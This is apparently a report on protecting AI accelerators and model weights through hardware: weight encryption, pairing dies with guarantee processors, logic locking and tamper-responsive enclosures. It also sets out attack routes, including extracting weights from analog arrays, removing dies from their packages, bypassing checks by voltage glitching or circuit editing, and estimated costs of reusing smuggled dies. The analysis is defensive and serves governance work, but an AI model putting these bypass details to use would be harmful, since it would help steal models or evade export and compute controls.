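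The weights have to be decrypted before use because the accelerator multiplies by their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature to run AI models at the scale and speed needed. The security of the scheme therefore depends on where decryption happens. Some accelerators, including the H100, can receive encrypted data and decrypt it themselves. For an unsecured die, the guarantee processor has to decrypt the weights and send them, like the firmware, across the board in readable form, where only the enclosure protects them.

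Cloud companies face a similar problem with accelerators that don't natively support confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a workaround they call bridging, which treats the accelerator as an extension of a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. The processor or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can allow only trusted programs to reach the accelerator. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can be treated as trusted, which is simpler but exposes more software to attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because data travel unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator.

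Bridging restricts other software on the server, but it doesn't stop someone from probing the wires. A guarantee processor inside an enclosure is better protected against probing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the accelerator's debugging and monitoring features must be off, because they could reveal the data. An unsecured die may have no reliable way to turn them off, in which case the enclosure must also block physical access to the contacts used for them.

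The guarantee processor can attest its identity to the key server, but an unsecured die cannot. The server therefore has no cryptographic evidence that the weights are going to an accelerator rather than to a device that records them.

If every guarantee processor could decrypt the whole file, one break-in would be enough to steal the model. But large models run on many accelerators at once, and each accelerator needs only its own share of the weights. A developer could encrypt each share with a different key and give each guarantee processor only the key it needs. A thief would then have to break into a full set of enclosures to steal the whole model.

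### Graphcore's trusted extensions

Engineers at Microsoft and Graphcore moved decryption onto the accelerator. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes their experimental extensions to Graphcore's GC200, a chip with about 900 megabytes of on-die memory. The GC200 was sent for manufacturing in 2020, and the team tested the extensions on a development board.

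The die contains four encryption engines on the path between the host computer and the processing cores. Each handles 16 gigabytes a second, so the four together can keep up with the host connection in both directions. The die also has a trusted mode, in which the host cannot read the chip's memory or change its settings. These additions take up less than 1% of the chip.

The root of trust is a separate commercial microcontroller on the board. It holds the device's secret, signs attestations and distributes keys. A second microcontroller starts the accelerators and connects the root of trust to them.

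A developer encrypts the model in a secure facility and uploads it. The developer then verifies the attestation and sends the decryption keys to the root of trust, which loads them into the engines on the die. The weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the connection to the accelerator, and become readable only inside the chip.

The keys, however, have to cross the board to reach the die. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that a physical attack on that wiring could reveal them. Their prototype also leaves the links between accelerators unencrypted. They propose to fix both problems in later chips by moving the root of trust onto the die and adding encryption engines to the links.

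Under the definition used here, the GC200 is an unsecured die even though it can decrypt its own data, because its root of trust is outside the die. Its trusted mode is also optional, since a hard reset clears the keys and returns the chip to normal mode, in which it runs unencrypted models. Someone who moved the die to another board would have to replace the microcontroller that starts it, but could then use it without any keys. The extensions protect a customer's data from the owner of the hardware. To restrict the owner as well, the die would have to block unencrypted models and check who supplied the keys.

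In tests, the extensions added little time to long jobs. Training the largest of three image-recognition models took 1,123 seconds with the extensions and 1,089 without, a difference of 3%. The overhead for the smallest model was 58%, but almost all of it came from setting up and closing the secure session, and only 4% of it came from encrypting data during the run. The prototype used one accelerator, and its startup program did not yet check the decrypted code against the expected measurement.

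Vaswani and colleagues wrote that significant work remained before the design could go into production, and it is unclear whether any of the design survives. SoftBank bought Graphcore in the summer of 2024 (Toon, 2026, *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*). It then put the team to work on a new chip called Izanagi, according to Peddie in *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*. Graphcore has advertised for a *Security Architect* to define the root of trust, secure boot and key management for AI servers based on Arm processors. The notice mentions Arm's own system for confidential computing, so the company may be replacing the 2020 design rather than finishing it.

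### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting an H100's traffic with AES-256, a standard cipher. AES-256 processes data in 14 rounds. At four operations per byte in each round, that comes to roughly 50 operations, and they add half as many again for a check that reveals altered data. The total is about 75 operations per byte. If a connection carries B bytes a second, encrypting it takes this share of the H100's rated speed:

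share = 75B/(1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Connection | Traffic per second | Operations per second | Share of the H100's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| To neighboring GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| To its own memory | 3 terabytes | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |

The calculation for the network connection in their report has a misprint. It shows 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11% again, but the printed answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

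Petrie and Aarne offer these figures only as orders of magnitude. An H100 reaches its rated speed when multiplying matrices, and a cipher is a different kind of calculation, so encryption on the GPU's ordinary circuits would probably take a larger share of its time than the figures suggest. Dedicated circuits need much less. Network cards with built-in encryption already handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, close to what the network connection needs. Matching the H100's memory traffic would take about 30 such cards. The delay can be very small because the cipher they consider generates a stream of scrambling bits that does not depend on the data, so the hardware can prepare those bits before the data arrive.

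The table assumes that each connection is always busy, but weights enter an accelerator only when someone loads a model. A small, slow guarantee processor can therefore protect the loading of weights, even though it could not encrypt all of an accelerator's traffic. For example, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 3 terabytes, and decrypting them once takes 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 0.11 seconds on one H100 at its rated speed. The model would need at least 38 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each accelerator's guarantee processor could decrypt only 1 gigabyte a second, loading would take about 80 seconds, which is tolerable for a model that then runs for days.

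The 11% figure applies only if someone might tap the connection between the accelerator and its memory. Digital accelerators read their weights from that memory repeatedly, so if the connection is encrypted, they must decrypt the same weights on every read. An analog array instead keeps the weights in the cells that do the multiplying. If the weights take up W bytes and cross the encrypted connection f times a second, decryption requires 75Wf operations a second.

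For example, suppose an analog chip the size of Mythic's M1, with 80 million one-byte weights, receives a new model once a day. Decrypting the model takes 6 billion operations a day. A digital chip that read the same weights from encrypted memory 1,000 times a second would need 6 trillion operations every second, which is about 86 million times as many over the day. The analog chip would still have to encrypt its inputs and outputs if they left the enclosure.

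The saving depends on the whole model fitting in the array. Lightmatter's photonic processor holds 65,536 weights at a time in its four cores, so one pass through a model with 10 billion weights would require about 150,000 refills. Its encryption overhead would therefore be closer to a digital chip's.

### What a removed die can still run

Without the key, a removed die cannot run the protected model, but it can still run any other. Several companies publish the weights of their models, and the best of these open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days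 earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Raschka notes that developers may have stronger unreleased models, so both measures could understate the new owner's disadvantage. Even so, withholding the protected weights would set back someone who needed a good general-purpose model by months rather than years.

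Encrypting weights before they are loaded would not hinder training, because a new model starts from random weights and training it requires no key. A die that can multiply matrices and exchange results with its neighbors can take part in the large training runs that limits on computation are meant to control.

Encryption also doesn't stop a company from breaking the rules with its own model, because the company usually has a readable copy from training and can load it onto any board. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss an exception in which developers could train the most dangerous models entirely inside trusted execution environments, so that even the developers never had readable weights. RAND's recommendations for such models include protection against physical attack and keys that the trusted environment creates and never releases. These measures would stop the company from running the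 existing model on removed dies, but not from training another.

While the die is in its enclosure, the guarantee processor could also refuse to load unapproved models. Like other forms of gating, this restriction would no longer apply if the die were moved to another board.

Encrypting the traffic between accelerators creates a somewhat larger obstacle. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme, each guarantee processor creates a session key for the data it sends and shares that key only with approved recipients. A removed die cannot read this traffic, so its new owner cannot secretly add it to a cluster of legitimate accelerators. A regulator could use the same method to confine a training run to a fixed set of accelerators. But removed dies can exchange unencrypted data with one another, so the new owner could build a separate cluster with enough of them and a network to connect them. A large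 operation would probably have planned for both.

### Weights that leave with an analog die

Some analog chips, including Mythic's M1 and IBM's HERMES, keep their weights when the power goes off. Anyone who removes such a die while it holds a protected model also takes the model.

The weights cannot simply stay encrypted inside the array. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (2020) explains that the array computes with the values in its cells, so those values have to represent the weights directly. Anyone who can read them can copy the model to another chip without paying for its training. Erasing the guarantee processor's keys would not prevent this, because the weights in the cells are no longer encrypted.

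Reading the weights may not require a microscope or a probe. The die multiplies inputs by its weights, and 256 independent multiplications are enough to determine a 256-by-256 matrix. HERMES has 64 such matrices, so 16,384 multiplications would be enough for the whole chip if the results had no noise. Averaging repeated measurements would reduce the noise, but it would not remove errors made when the cells were programmed. The new owner could also run the model on the die without extracting the weights.

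At present, this risk mostly affects small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 37,500 M1 chips, and the models that fit on one or a few chips are typically for tasks such as recognizing images, though they can still be valuable to the companies that trained them. The risk also weakens one of the advantages of analog chips. They keep weights in place for a long time, which keeps the overhead of encryption low but also leaves the weights exposed.

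Photonic dies that set their weights with heaters or control voltages do not have this problem. They lose the settings when the power goes off, unless the electronics in the same package store a copy.

#### Defenses and their costs

One defense is to store encrypted weights and decrypt them for each use. According to the *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023), this adds significant delay and energy use in arrays of memristors (resistive memory cells), because the chip has to decrypt the weights and rewrite the cells each time. The rewriting also wears out memory with limited endurance.

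The method is more practical if storage and multiplication happen in separate circuits. *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) describes a ferroelectric memory that holds encrypted weights and decrypts them on the way to a digital multiplier. In simulations of seven neural networks, the added delay was 95% lower on average than with ordinary AES and 50% lower than with an earlier ferroelectric design. A thief who read the memory would get only encrypted weights. But the design does not support analog multiplication inside the memory, so it does not help a chip like HERMES.

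Encrypting only the most important bits takes less work. *SNNGX* (2024) uses an automated search to find the bits that most reduce a model's accuracy when altered. In the networks it covers, which perform small recognition tasks such as identifying digits and gestures, these bits make up between 0.000045% and 0.016% of the total, and encrypting them is 870 to 100,000 times more efficient than encrypting randomly chosen bits. The remaining bits are still readable, so a thief with suitable training examples might be able to repair the model for much less than the cost of training it. A developer would want evidence on whether such a repair is possible before relying on so little encryption.

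Other designs store the weights in a disguised form that the array can still use. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes a circuit that rearranges data according to a secret key, plus extra columns that carry a watermark. In simulations, each mechanism added less than 10% to the area, delay and power. The watermark helps an owner prove that a leaked model is theirs, but does not stop anyone from using the model.

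*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) presents a method that uses keys from physically unclonable functions to disguise network weights that have only two possible values. The hardware can compute without first restoring the original weights, and with less overhead than fully homomorphic encryption. Modern language models generally use more precise weights, so this method would not work for them without changes.

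As with analog locks, the protection depends largely on where the key comes from. If a physically unclonable function on the die produces the key, the stored model may work just as well on a new board, and the design only prevents someone from copying the weights to a second chip. If the guarantee processor supplies the key at every start, a new owner of the removed die cannot readily use the model stored on it.

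The 2023 survey also mentions a defense that uses a defect in some memristors. Repeated reading gradually changes their resistance, so a stored model deteriorates unless someone refreshes it. If a die were removed and its new owner had no copy of the weights, the protected model would slowly become unusable. Legitimate owners would need regular downtime and extra energy to reprogram the cells. The new owner could still read the weights before they deteriorated, or write a different model into the cells.

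Most of these defenses require circuits that existing unsecured dies lack. A manufacturer willing to add them could also add a root of trust, which would protect the die's computing power as well as the model. For analog dies already in use, the safest choice may be to load only models whose loss the owner can accept.

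## Pairing a die with its board

A manufacturer that can add circuits to a die can use them to pair the die with its board or guarantee processor. The board can check that it still has the right die, or the die can check that it is still on the right board. Some unsecured dies could pass the board's check without added circuits, because they already have variations that a board can measure. But only a check by the die can stop it from working elsewhere, and an unsecured die lacks the circuits for it.

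### When the board checks the die

In the simplest check, the guarantee processor reads the serial number stored in the die and compares it with the one the factory recorded. This catches accidental swaps, but a serial number is not secret, so a cheap substitute could send the same one.

Physical variations between dies are harder to copy. Karimian explains in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) that ordinary on-chip memory can serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF), because many of its cells tend to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, every time the power comes on. A digital die with no security circuits may therefore still have a usable fingerprint, provided the guarantee processor can read the memory before firmware overwrites it.

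Two readings of the same die rarely match exactly, since temperature, voltage, noise and age all affect them. The check therefore needs some tolerance. If r is the factory's record, m is a new measurement and D(m, r) is the distance between them, the guarantee processor accepts the die if

D(m, r) ≤ τ

For bit strings, D is the number of positions at which the two strings differ. A false rejection occurs when the right die gives a distance above τ, and a false acceptance when a different die gives a distance of τ or less. Raising τ makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common.

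*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) presents a PUF for the interposer, the layer that connects the dies in some packages. In simulations, repeated readings of the same device differed on 2% of bits, and readings of different devices differed on about 46%. For a 256-bit fingerprint, that is an average of 5 differing bits for the right device and 118 for a wrong one. If the bits were independent and τ were 50, both error rates would be below one in 10¹⁶. The actual rates would be higher, because real bits are not fully independent and some devices will be noisier than average.

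Measurements on real boards are less conclusive. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) sent weak signals into the power wiring of circuit boards and recorded how much came back at 5,000 frequencies. The reflection depends on the electrical impedance of everything on the supply, including the die. They reject a chip if its reflection is more than six standard deviations from the average for genuine chips. They measured 12 genuine microcontrollers of one type and 10 of another, then aged one chip of each type by running it for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3. Both aged chips stood out at some frequencies.

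Two detections out of two are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. The results don't measure the false rejection rate, because no measurement in a set of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the set's own average. For 12 chips the limit is 3.2, so none of the genuine chips could have failed a test with a threshold of six standard deviations. Pairing also requires telling one new die from another of the same type, but the experiment separated old chips from new ones, and the genuine chips gave very similar curves.

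*PDNPulse* (2022) is closer to the problem of a swapped die. It describes replacing the FPGAs on four development boards (two each of two models) with recycled ones and looking for the change in the boards' impedance. On one model, a single threshold misclassified some boards.

Analog and photonic dies may be easier to recognize, because their calibration data already record thousands of variations. The 64-by-64 photonic mesh described earlier has 4,032 phases. If each has an independent, random offset, two meshes differ by an average of π/2 per phase. A threshold of π/4 would be about 55 standard deviations below that average, and the right die would fail only if it drifted by an average of an eighth of a cycle per phase. Even without this comparison, the guarantee processor would have a crude check, since the wrong die would compute nonsense with the stored calibration data. The processor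 would have to update its record as the die aged, but only after the die had passed a check against the old record.

With these methods, if a covert adversary took a good die and left a defective one in its place, the guarantee processor could report the change or refuse to start. But the good die would still work on another board.

A PUF on the die can also supply a secret key for the die's own check. Every bit of the key must be correct, and if 2% of the bits are wrong on average, the chance that all 256 are correct is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%. The factory therefore stores extra data for error correction. If the valid words of the error-correcting code differ from one another in at least d places, the die can recover the original key when up to (d − 1)/2 (rounded down) bits have changed. The die still needs circuits that use the key and can block the computation.

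### When the die checks the board

The 2024 flexHEG report exempted cryptographically paired accelerators from its warning about removed chips. A basic version of such pairing works as follows.

1. The die starts with an essential function switched off and generates a random number, N.
2. It sends N and its own identifier, ID, to the guarantee processor.
3. If the license is valid and the enclosure is intact, the guarantee processor signs both with its private key, k, and returns the signature s = Sign(k, N, ID).
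4. The die checks s using the matching public key, K, which it stores permanently.
5. If the signature is valid, the die switches the function on for a limited number of operations and then repeats the exchange. If not, the function stays off.

The public key K lets the die distinguish a genuine signature from one that a new owner made with another key. K need not be secret, but it must be permanent, or the new owner could replace it. The random number prevents replay of earlier signatures. The check must control a function that the new owner cannot do without or supply from outside. The limit on operations stops someone from starting the die legitimately and then disconnecting the guarantee processor.

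*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the public key in the circuit pattern, so every die of a design has the same key. The die can use this key to verify that a license comes from the authorizer, but not to identify the board it is on. To tie the die to one guarantee processor, the authorizer could sign a certificate that lists the die's ID and that processor's public key. The die would check the certificate, then use the key in it to check the guarantee processor's responses. Alternatively, the factory could write the guarantee processor's key into fuses on the die during assembly. The paper uses a fixed key because writing keys after manufacture allows mistakes or deliberate misconfiguration.

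Letting a die work with any certified guarantee processor would make repairs easier, and a regulator may not mind which one is used so long as it enforces the rules. But one processor might then unlock a thousand dies on other boards. Tying each processor to one die prevents this, but does not stop someone from forwarding a removed die's challenge over a network to the original processor. The die could limit how long it waits for an answer, but the limit must allow time to compute a signature, which can be long enough for a message to cross a city. A more dependable defense is for the processor to erase its private key when someone opens the enclosure.

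The die also has to be locked from the day it is made. If it works before it is paired, a thief can steal it from the warehouse and use it. If it stays off until paired, the factory needs a way to test it, and whoever can authorize a pairing can also unlock stolen dies. When a guarantee processor fails, either the expensive accelerator becomes useless or someone must be able to pair it with a new processor, which creates a similar risk.

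### How little circuitry is enough

The full exchange needs a public-key signature check, but a password or a lightweight cipher would be smaller. The sizes below for these two options are rough estimates.

| Check on the die | Permanent data on the die | Approximate size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed password | A secret number for each die | A few hundred gates | Anyone who records the password can reuse it |
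| Selected secret bits | 10,000 secret bits | The memory and a small selection circuit | Every license reveals some of the bits |
| Lightweight cipher | A secret key for each die | 2,000 to 3,000 gates | Anyone who reads the key can imitate the guarantee processor |
| Public-key signature | A public key | 9,000 gates | Size, and possibly future quantum computers |

A fixed password would protect the die better than its vulnerability to replay suggests. The guarantee processor would send the password to the die at each start, but an attacker could record and replay it only by tapping the wiring inside a working enclosure. If opening the enclosure made the processor erase the password before the attacker could record it, the attacker would have a die that needed an unknown 128-bit number. The protection would then depend on the enclosure, on nobody reading the password from the die itself,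 and on the manufacturer keeping no copy that could leak.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes the selected-bits design as a backup in case someone breaks the cryptography. The authorizer has a copy of the die's 10,000 secret bits. For each license, the die picks 50 positions at random, and the license must contain the bits at those positions. A hundred monthly licenses reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about half the bits in the next request and would have to guess the other 25. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

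Lightweight ciphers are encryption methods for very small devices, such as identification tags and sensors. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, compare several, including PRESENT, which fits in fewer than 2,000 gates. The die and the guarantee processor would hold the same secret key, and the processor would prove it has the key by encrypting a random number from the die. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also suggests a version that uses AES, and gives its size as 20 square micrometers in a 40-nanometer process. That area fits only a few dozen gates, so the figure is probably an error for a much larger one.

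A public-key check needs the most circuitry, but leaves no secret on the die for an attacker to read. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites a design for the signature check with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, the total is roughly 40,000 transistors, including the other parts, which are much smaller. One published random number generator, for example, needs 70 transistors. With 128-bit random numbers, a new request would have about a one in 10²⁵ chance of matching any earlier license, even after 36 trillion licenses.

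#### Thousands of blocks or a hundred

If a chip has only one security check, an attacker has to defeat only that one. Petrie and Aarne warn that a brief, well-timed disturbance of a chip's voltage can make a signature check pass when it should fail. That is one reason *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the die. A block might contain a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of the data's address. Designers would put the switch's transistors right beside those of the block's security check, so that an attempt to alter the check would risk breaking the switch.

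Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but 40% of a die with one billion transistors, which no manufacturer would accept. A hundred blocks would take up 0.4% of that die.

Whether a hundred blocks would be enough depends on how reliably an attacker can disable one without damaging the die. If the chance of success for each block is q, the chance of disabling all n blocks is qⁿ.

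| Success rate per block | Dies that survive with 100 blocks | Dies that survive with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |

The edits would also take time. At an assumed ten minutes per block, a die with 100 blocks would take about 17 hours, and 10,000 such dies would keep 20 machines busy for about a year. With 10,000 blocks per die, the same machines would need about 95 years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to protect groups of more than 10,000 chips, mainly against a secret billion-dollar project. For a group of 10,000 chips, the attacker could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so a hundred blocks might not be enough if the edits were reliable.

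The paper argues that the blocks on leading accelerators would not be easy to defeat by circuit editing, because the smallest features on these dies are finer than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Analog and photonic dies made with older processes have larger features and lack this protection. A small die made with an old process therefore has room for fewer blocks, and each is easier to defeat.

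An attacker may not have to defeat every block. Manufacturers routinely sell accelerators with some faulty cores switched off, and neural networks tolerate many small errors, which weakens the paper's claim that breaking any local part of an AI chip makes the overall computation faulty. If each of 100 blocks controlled a separate core, someone who defeated 90 could use about 90% of the die. Putting the blocks on paths that all the cores share would avoid this, but there are fewer such places.

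### Analog arrays and passive photonic dies

An analog memory grid has no spare logic in which to hide a security block. A grid of 256 by 256 cells with one transistor each has about 65,500 transistors, and a single security block would have more than half that number. Putting a block inside the grid would also interrupt the regular pattern of cells and wires.

A block would be better placed in the circuits around the grid, where it could control the converters that feed the rows and read the columns, or the controller that times them. On a chip like HERMES, which has 64 grids and its converters on the die, one block per grid would add about 2.6 million transistors. The rows and columns have no contacts of their own on the outside of the package, so a new owner could not simply attach other converters. The block should stop the converters altogether, because a network trained to tolerate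 noise might still work if the block only disturbed a few cells. Controlling only the circuits that write weights would also be too weak, because a model already in the cells could still run.

On older processes, the blocks would take up noticeable space. A simple gate occupies roughly 10 square micrometers in a 180-nanometer process, so a 9,000-gate check would occupy about 0.09 square millimeters. Ten checks would take up 2% of a 50-square-millimeter die, and a hundred would take up 18%.

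If the converters are on another die, the array has no suitable place for a block. A passive photonic die has the same problem because it consists of waveguides, splitters and heaters, and has no transistors to generate a random number or check a signature. A heater gives the same phase for the same voltage, whoever supplies it. A designer could make the die stop light from passing unless certain voltages were present, but the new owner could find those voltages by measurement, just as they could recover calibration data.

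Some factories can make transistors and photonic parts on the same silicon. A die made this way could hold a security block that controls its heaters or its light input. The check has to be elsewhere in the package for existing passive dies and for new ones whose makers want to keep the cheaper process.

### Security elsewhere in the package

A package-level check is useful only if the computing die is hard to separate from it. The best place for the check is a die that also performs an essential function, such as the control die of a photonic processor.

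A chiplet (a small die designed to share a package with others) that only handles security is much easier to discard. If the compute die doesn't check for it, the new owner only has to restore any connections that passed through it. AMD's protection die is paired with the compute die inside the package, and the compute die will not boot without it. However, this pairing relies on a check in the compute die.

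Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor could be a separate chiplet or part of another die, such as a memory die. Memory makers are trying to add processors to high-bandwidth memory, which every leading accelerator needs. A check in the memory stack could withhold data from an accelerator that lacked a license. To bypass the check, a thief would have to replace the original stacks with ordinary ones, which an unsecured compute die would still accept. Five stacks would cost about $20,000 at the prices smugglers reported in November 2026.

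#### Interposers that enforce rules

An active interposer contains logic as well as wiring. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) used one to restrict communication between chiplets that might be malicious. Every message between chiplets has to pass through the interposer, which assigns each chiplet a fixed identity and blocks messages that break its rules. They designed a system with 64 small Arm cores and tested it in simulation. A trusted factory would make only the interposer, on an older and cheaper process, and the system's maker would buy the chiplets on the open market. They rejected a passive interposer with a dedicated security chiplet partly because that chiplet would be a bottleneck for all communication.

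A guarantee processor in an active interposer would be well placed to monitor an unsecured die and cut off its communications. But Nabeel and colleagues' system is designed to protect an honest owner from bad chiplets, and they exclude physical attacks by the end user. The chiplets are ordinary, unmodified products, so they would also work on an interposer that doesn't enforce security rules.

Other research on packages has produced ways to authenticate a chiplet to the rest of the package, but these don't stop the chiplet from working in a different package. *InterPUF* detects counterfeit or substituted chiplets and adds at most 0.23% to the interposer's area. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) splits the verification among several parties so that the package needs no dedicated security chiplet, and *AuthenTree* (2025) similarly avoids depending on one trusted component. Tashdid and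 colleagues point out that a company assembling a package from other companies' chiplets cannot modify them, so defenses such as logic locking do not directly apply.

#### The cost of separating the dies

Package-level security can still make reuse much more expensive. In the earlier cost example, a $20,000 die moved in its original package cost $25,760 by the time it was working again. Suppose instead that the attacker has to extract the die from its package, which costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time. A new package and board cost $5,000 per unit, and designing them costs $20 million. For 10,000 units, each working accelerator then costs

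(20,000 + 1,000)/0.5 + 5,000 + 20,000,000/10,000 = $49,000

That is nearly two and a half times the value of the die. Five new memory stacks would raise the total to $69,000. Both figures are above the roughly doubled prices that Chinese buyers have paid for banned Blackwell systems. If the assumptions are about right, package-level security could therefore deter a commercial buyer, though a state that could not get accelerators any other way might still pay.

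The yield is the most uncertain number, because the trade in recovered memory provides little evidence of how many computing dies would survive extraction. If 80% survived, the cost without new memory would fall to $33,250.

### Logic locking

Logic locking mixes a key into a circuit's ordinary logic, whereas a security block makes a yes-or-no decision that an attacker can try to override. The designer adds gates with extra inputs, and the circuit gives correct results only if those inputs have the right values. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) explains that logic locking was originally meant to stop untrusted factories from copying designs and to hinder reverse engineering.

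In the usual scheme, which Aksoy and colleagues describe, the factory makes the chip without knowing the key, and the designer stores the key in the chip's tamper-proof memory before selling the chip. As with analog locks, a stored key moves with the die, so pairing would require the guarantee processor to supply the key each time the die starts. The key would then have the main weakness of a fixed password, since anyone who recorded it could reuse it. Giving each die a different key would limit the damage from a single recording, but would require extra circuits, because dies from the same mask normally have the same logic and therefore the same key.

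Logic locking also has a poor security record. Researchers broke the early schemes with automated reasoning tools that compared a locked design with a working chip and ruled out wrong keys. Karimian concludes that key length alone is not a meaningful guarantee. Later schemes made these attacks extremely slow by ensuring that each wrong key gave wrong outputs for very few inputs. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) reports that the circuits added by these schemes leave recognizable traces in the design, from which researchers have extracted keys, and that an almost correct key can produce almost no errors in normal use.

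The second problem is especially serious for an AI accelerator. If a wrong key spoiled one multiplication in four billion, a die performing 100 trillion multiplications a second would make about 25,000 errors a second. That would ruin some software, but many neural networks would probably be unaffected if the errors were small, and a new owner could repeat or check the calculations that mattered. A lock for an accelerator therefore needs wrong keys to cause frequent, large errors, whereas the later schemes made the key harder to search for by making errors rare.

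Using strong encryption inside the lock doesn't necessarily solve this. Aksoy and colleagues showed that an attacker could separate AES from the protected circuit in an earlier scheme and recover the original design. Their own scheme combines a lightweight cipher with logic locking and disguises the connections between them. On one large test circuit, an older scheme produced a design with almost 60 times the area of theirs. They report that their scheme resists known attacks, but the designers of several schemes that were later broken had reported the same.

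A manufacturer designing a new die would probably do better with an ordinary signature check, whose cryptography has had far more scrutiny. The manufacturer could also add locking to make the check harder to remove.

### Open designs for new dies

A startup that wants a root of trust can use an existing open-source design. OpenTitan, which Google announced in 2019 and the nonprofit lowRISC manages, is a design for a security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, a root of trust that a designer can build into a larger chip such as a processor or accelerator. Outsiders can inspect both designs, which matters if rival states have to trust them.

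A chip based on OpenTitan could form part of a guarantee processor, while Caliptra could go in the accelerator die or, for an analog or photonic product, in its control die. Caliptra contains a small processor, memory and several cryptographic engines, so it is much larger than one of the security blocks. A leading digital accelerator would have plenty of room for it, but a small analog die on an old process might not.

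Neither design pairs a die with its board by default, because secure boot and attestation can work on any board. The accelerator's designer would still have to add firmware that requires a fresh signature from the guarantee processor, and a circuit that keeps the die from computing until the signature arrives.

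## Disabling the die when the enclosure is opened

A tamper-responsive enclosure could stop even an unsecured die from being used on any board by ruining it before anyone could take it out. This wouldn't require any change to the die's design, whereas manufacturers have to design a signature check into a die before they make it.

Sensors have to detect the breach, a circuit has to decide that the signal is real, and stored energy has to reach the die and damage it. All of this must happen before the attacker can interfere. If a tool has to travel a distance d from the sensing layer to the nearest vulnerable part of the response system, and moves at speed v, the condition is

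t(sense) + t(decide) + t(damage) < d/v

A tool moving at 10 millimeters a second crosses 5 millimeters of clearance in half a second, while one moving at a meter a second crosses it in 5 milliseconds.

### Detecting a breach

Many designs use a conductive mesh, a pattern of thin wires winding back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit measures the wires' resistance or capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), which changes if a wire is broken or displaced. With wires of width w and gaps of width g, a round hole of diameter 2w + g must cut completely through at least one wire, wherever it is. If the wires and gaps are each 0.1 millimeters wide, that diameter is 0.3 millimeters. A smaller hole may only make a wire thinner, so the circuit must also detect slight changes.

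Radio sensing covers the space inside the enclosure as well as its walls. O'Gara and colleagues describe a transmitter that broadcasts inside the enclosure while a receiver records how the waves reflect and spread. Opening the wall or inserting a tool would probably change the pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype's developers had tested it only with metallic probes, so it is unclear how well it detects other materials. They also suggest sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and rate of temperature change. Several sensors could each trigger the response independently, so an attacker could not stop it by disabling one part.

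Enclosures for security chips have used such methods for decades, but AI accelerators produce far more heat. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, which has to get out through the protected boundary. Petrie and colleagues calculate what would happen if the heat passed through a solid copper wall. The temperature difference across the wall is

ΔT = PL/(kA)

where P is the heat flow, L the wall's thickness, k the conductivity of copper and A the area of the die. For 700 watts, 2 centimeters of copper and a die of 820 square millimeters, the difference is about 42°C, so with the outside at 20°C the die would reach 62°C. At 1,200 watts, a die of the same size would reach about 93°C, and the joints between materials would add to both figures.

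The alternatives use a fluid to carry the heat. Air could pass through metalized foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool. The radio sensor could check the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and release its heat at the wall. Either way, the sensors would have to distinguish an intrusion from the changes in temperature and flow caused by the accelerator's changing workload.

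### Batteries and enclosure PUFs

If the sensors ran only on external power, an attacker could unplug the accelerator before opening the enclosure. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues say the usual solution is a battery-backed circuit that monitors the enclosure continuously, but that its disadvantages often hamper adoption. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power also triggers the response, so capacitors must already hold the energy for it.

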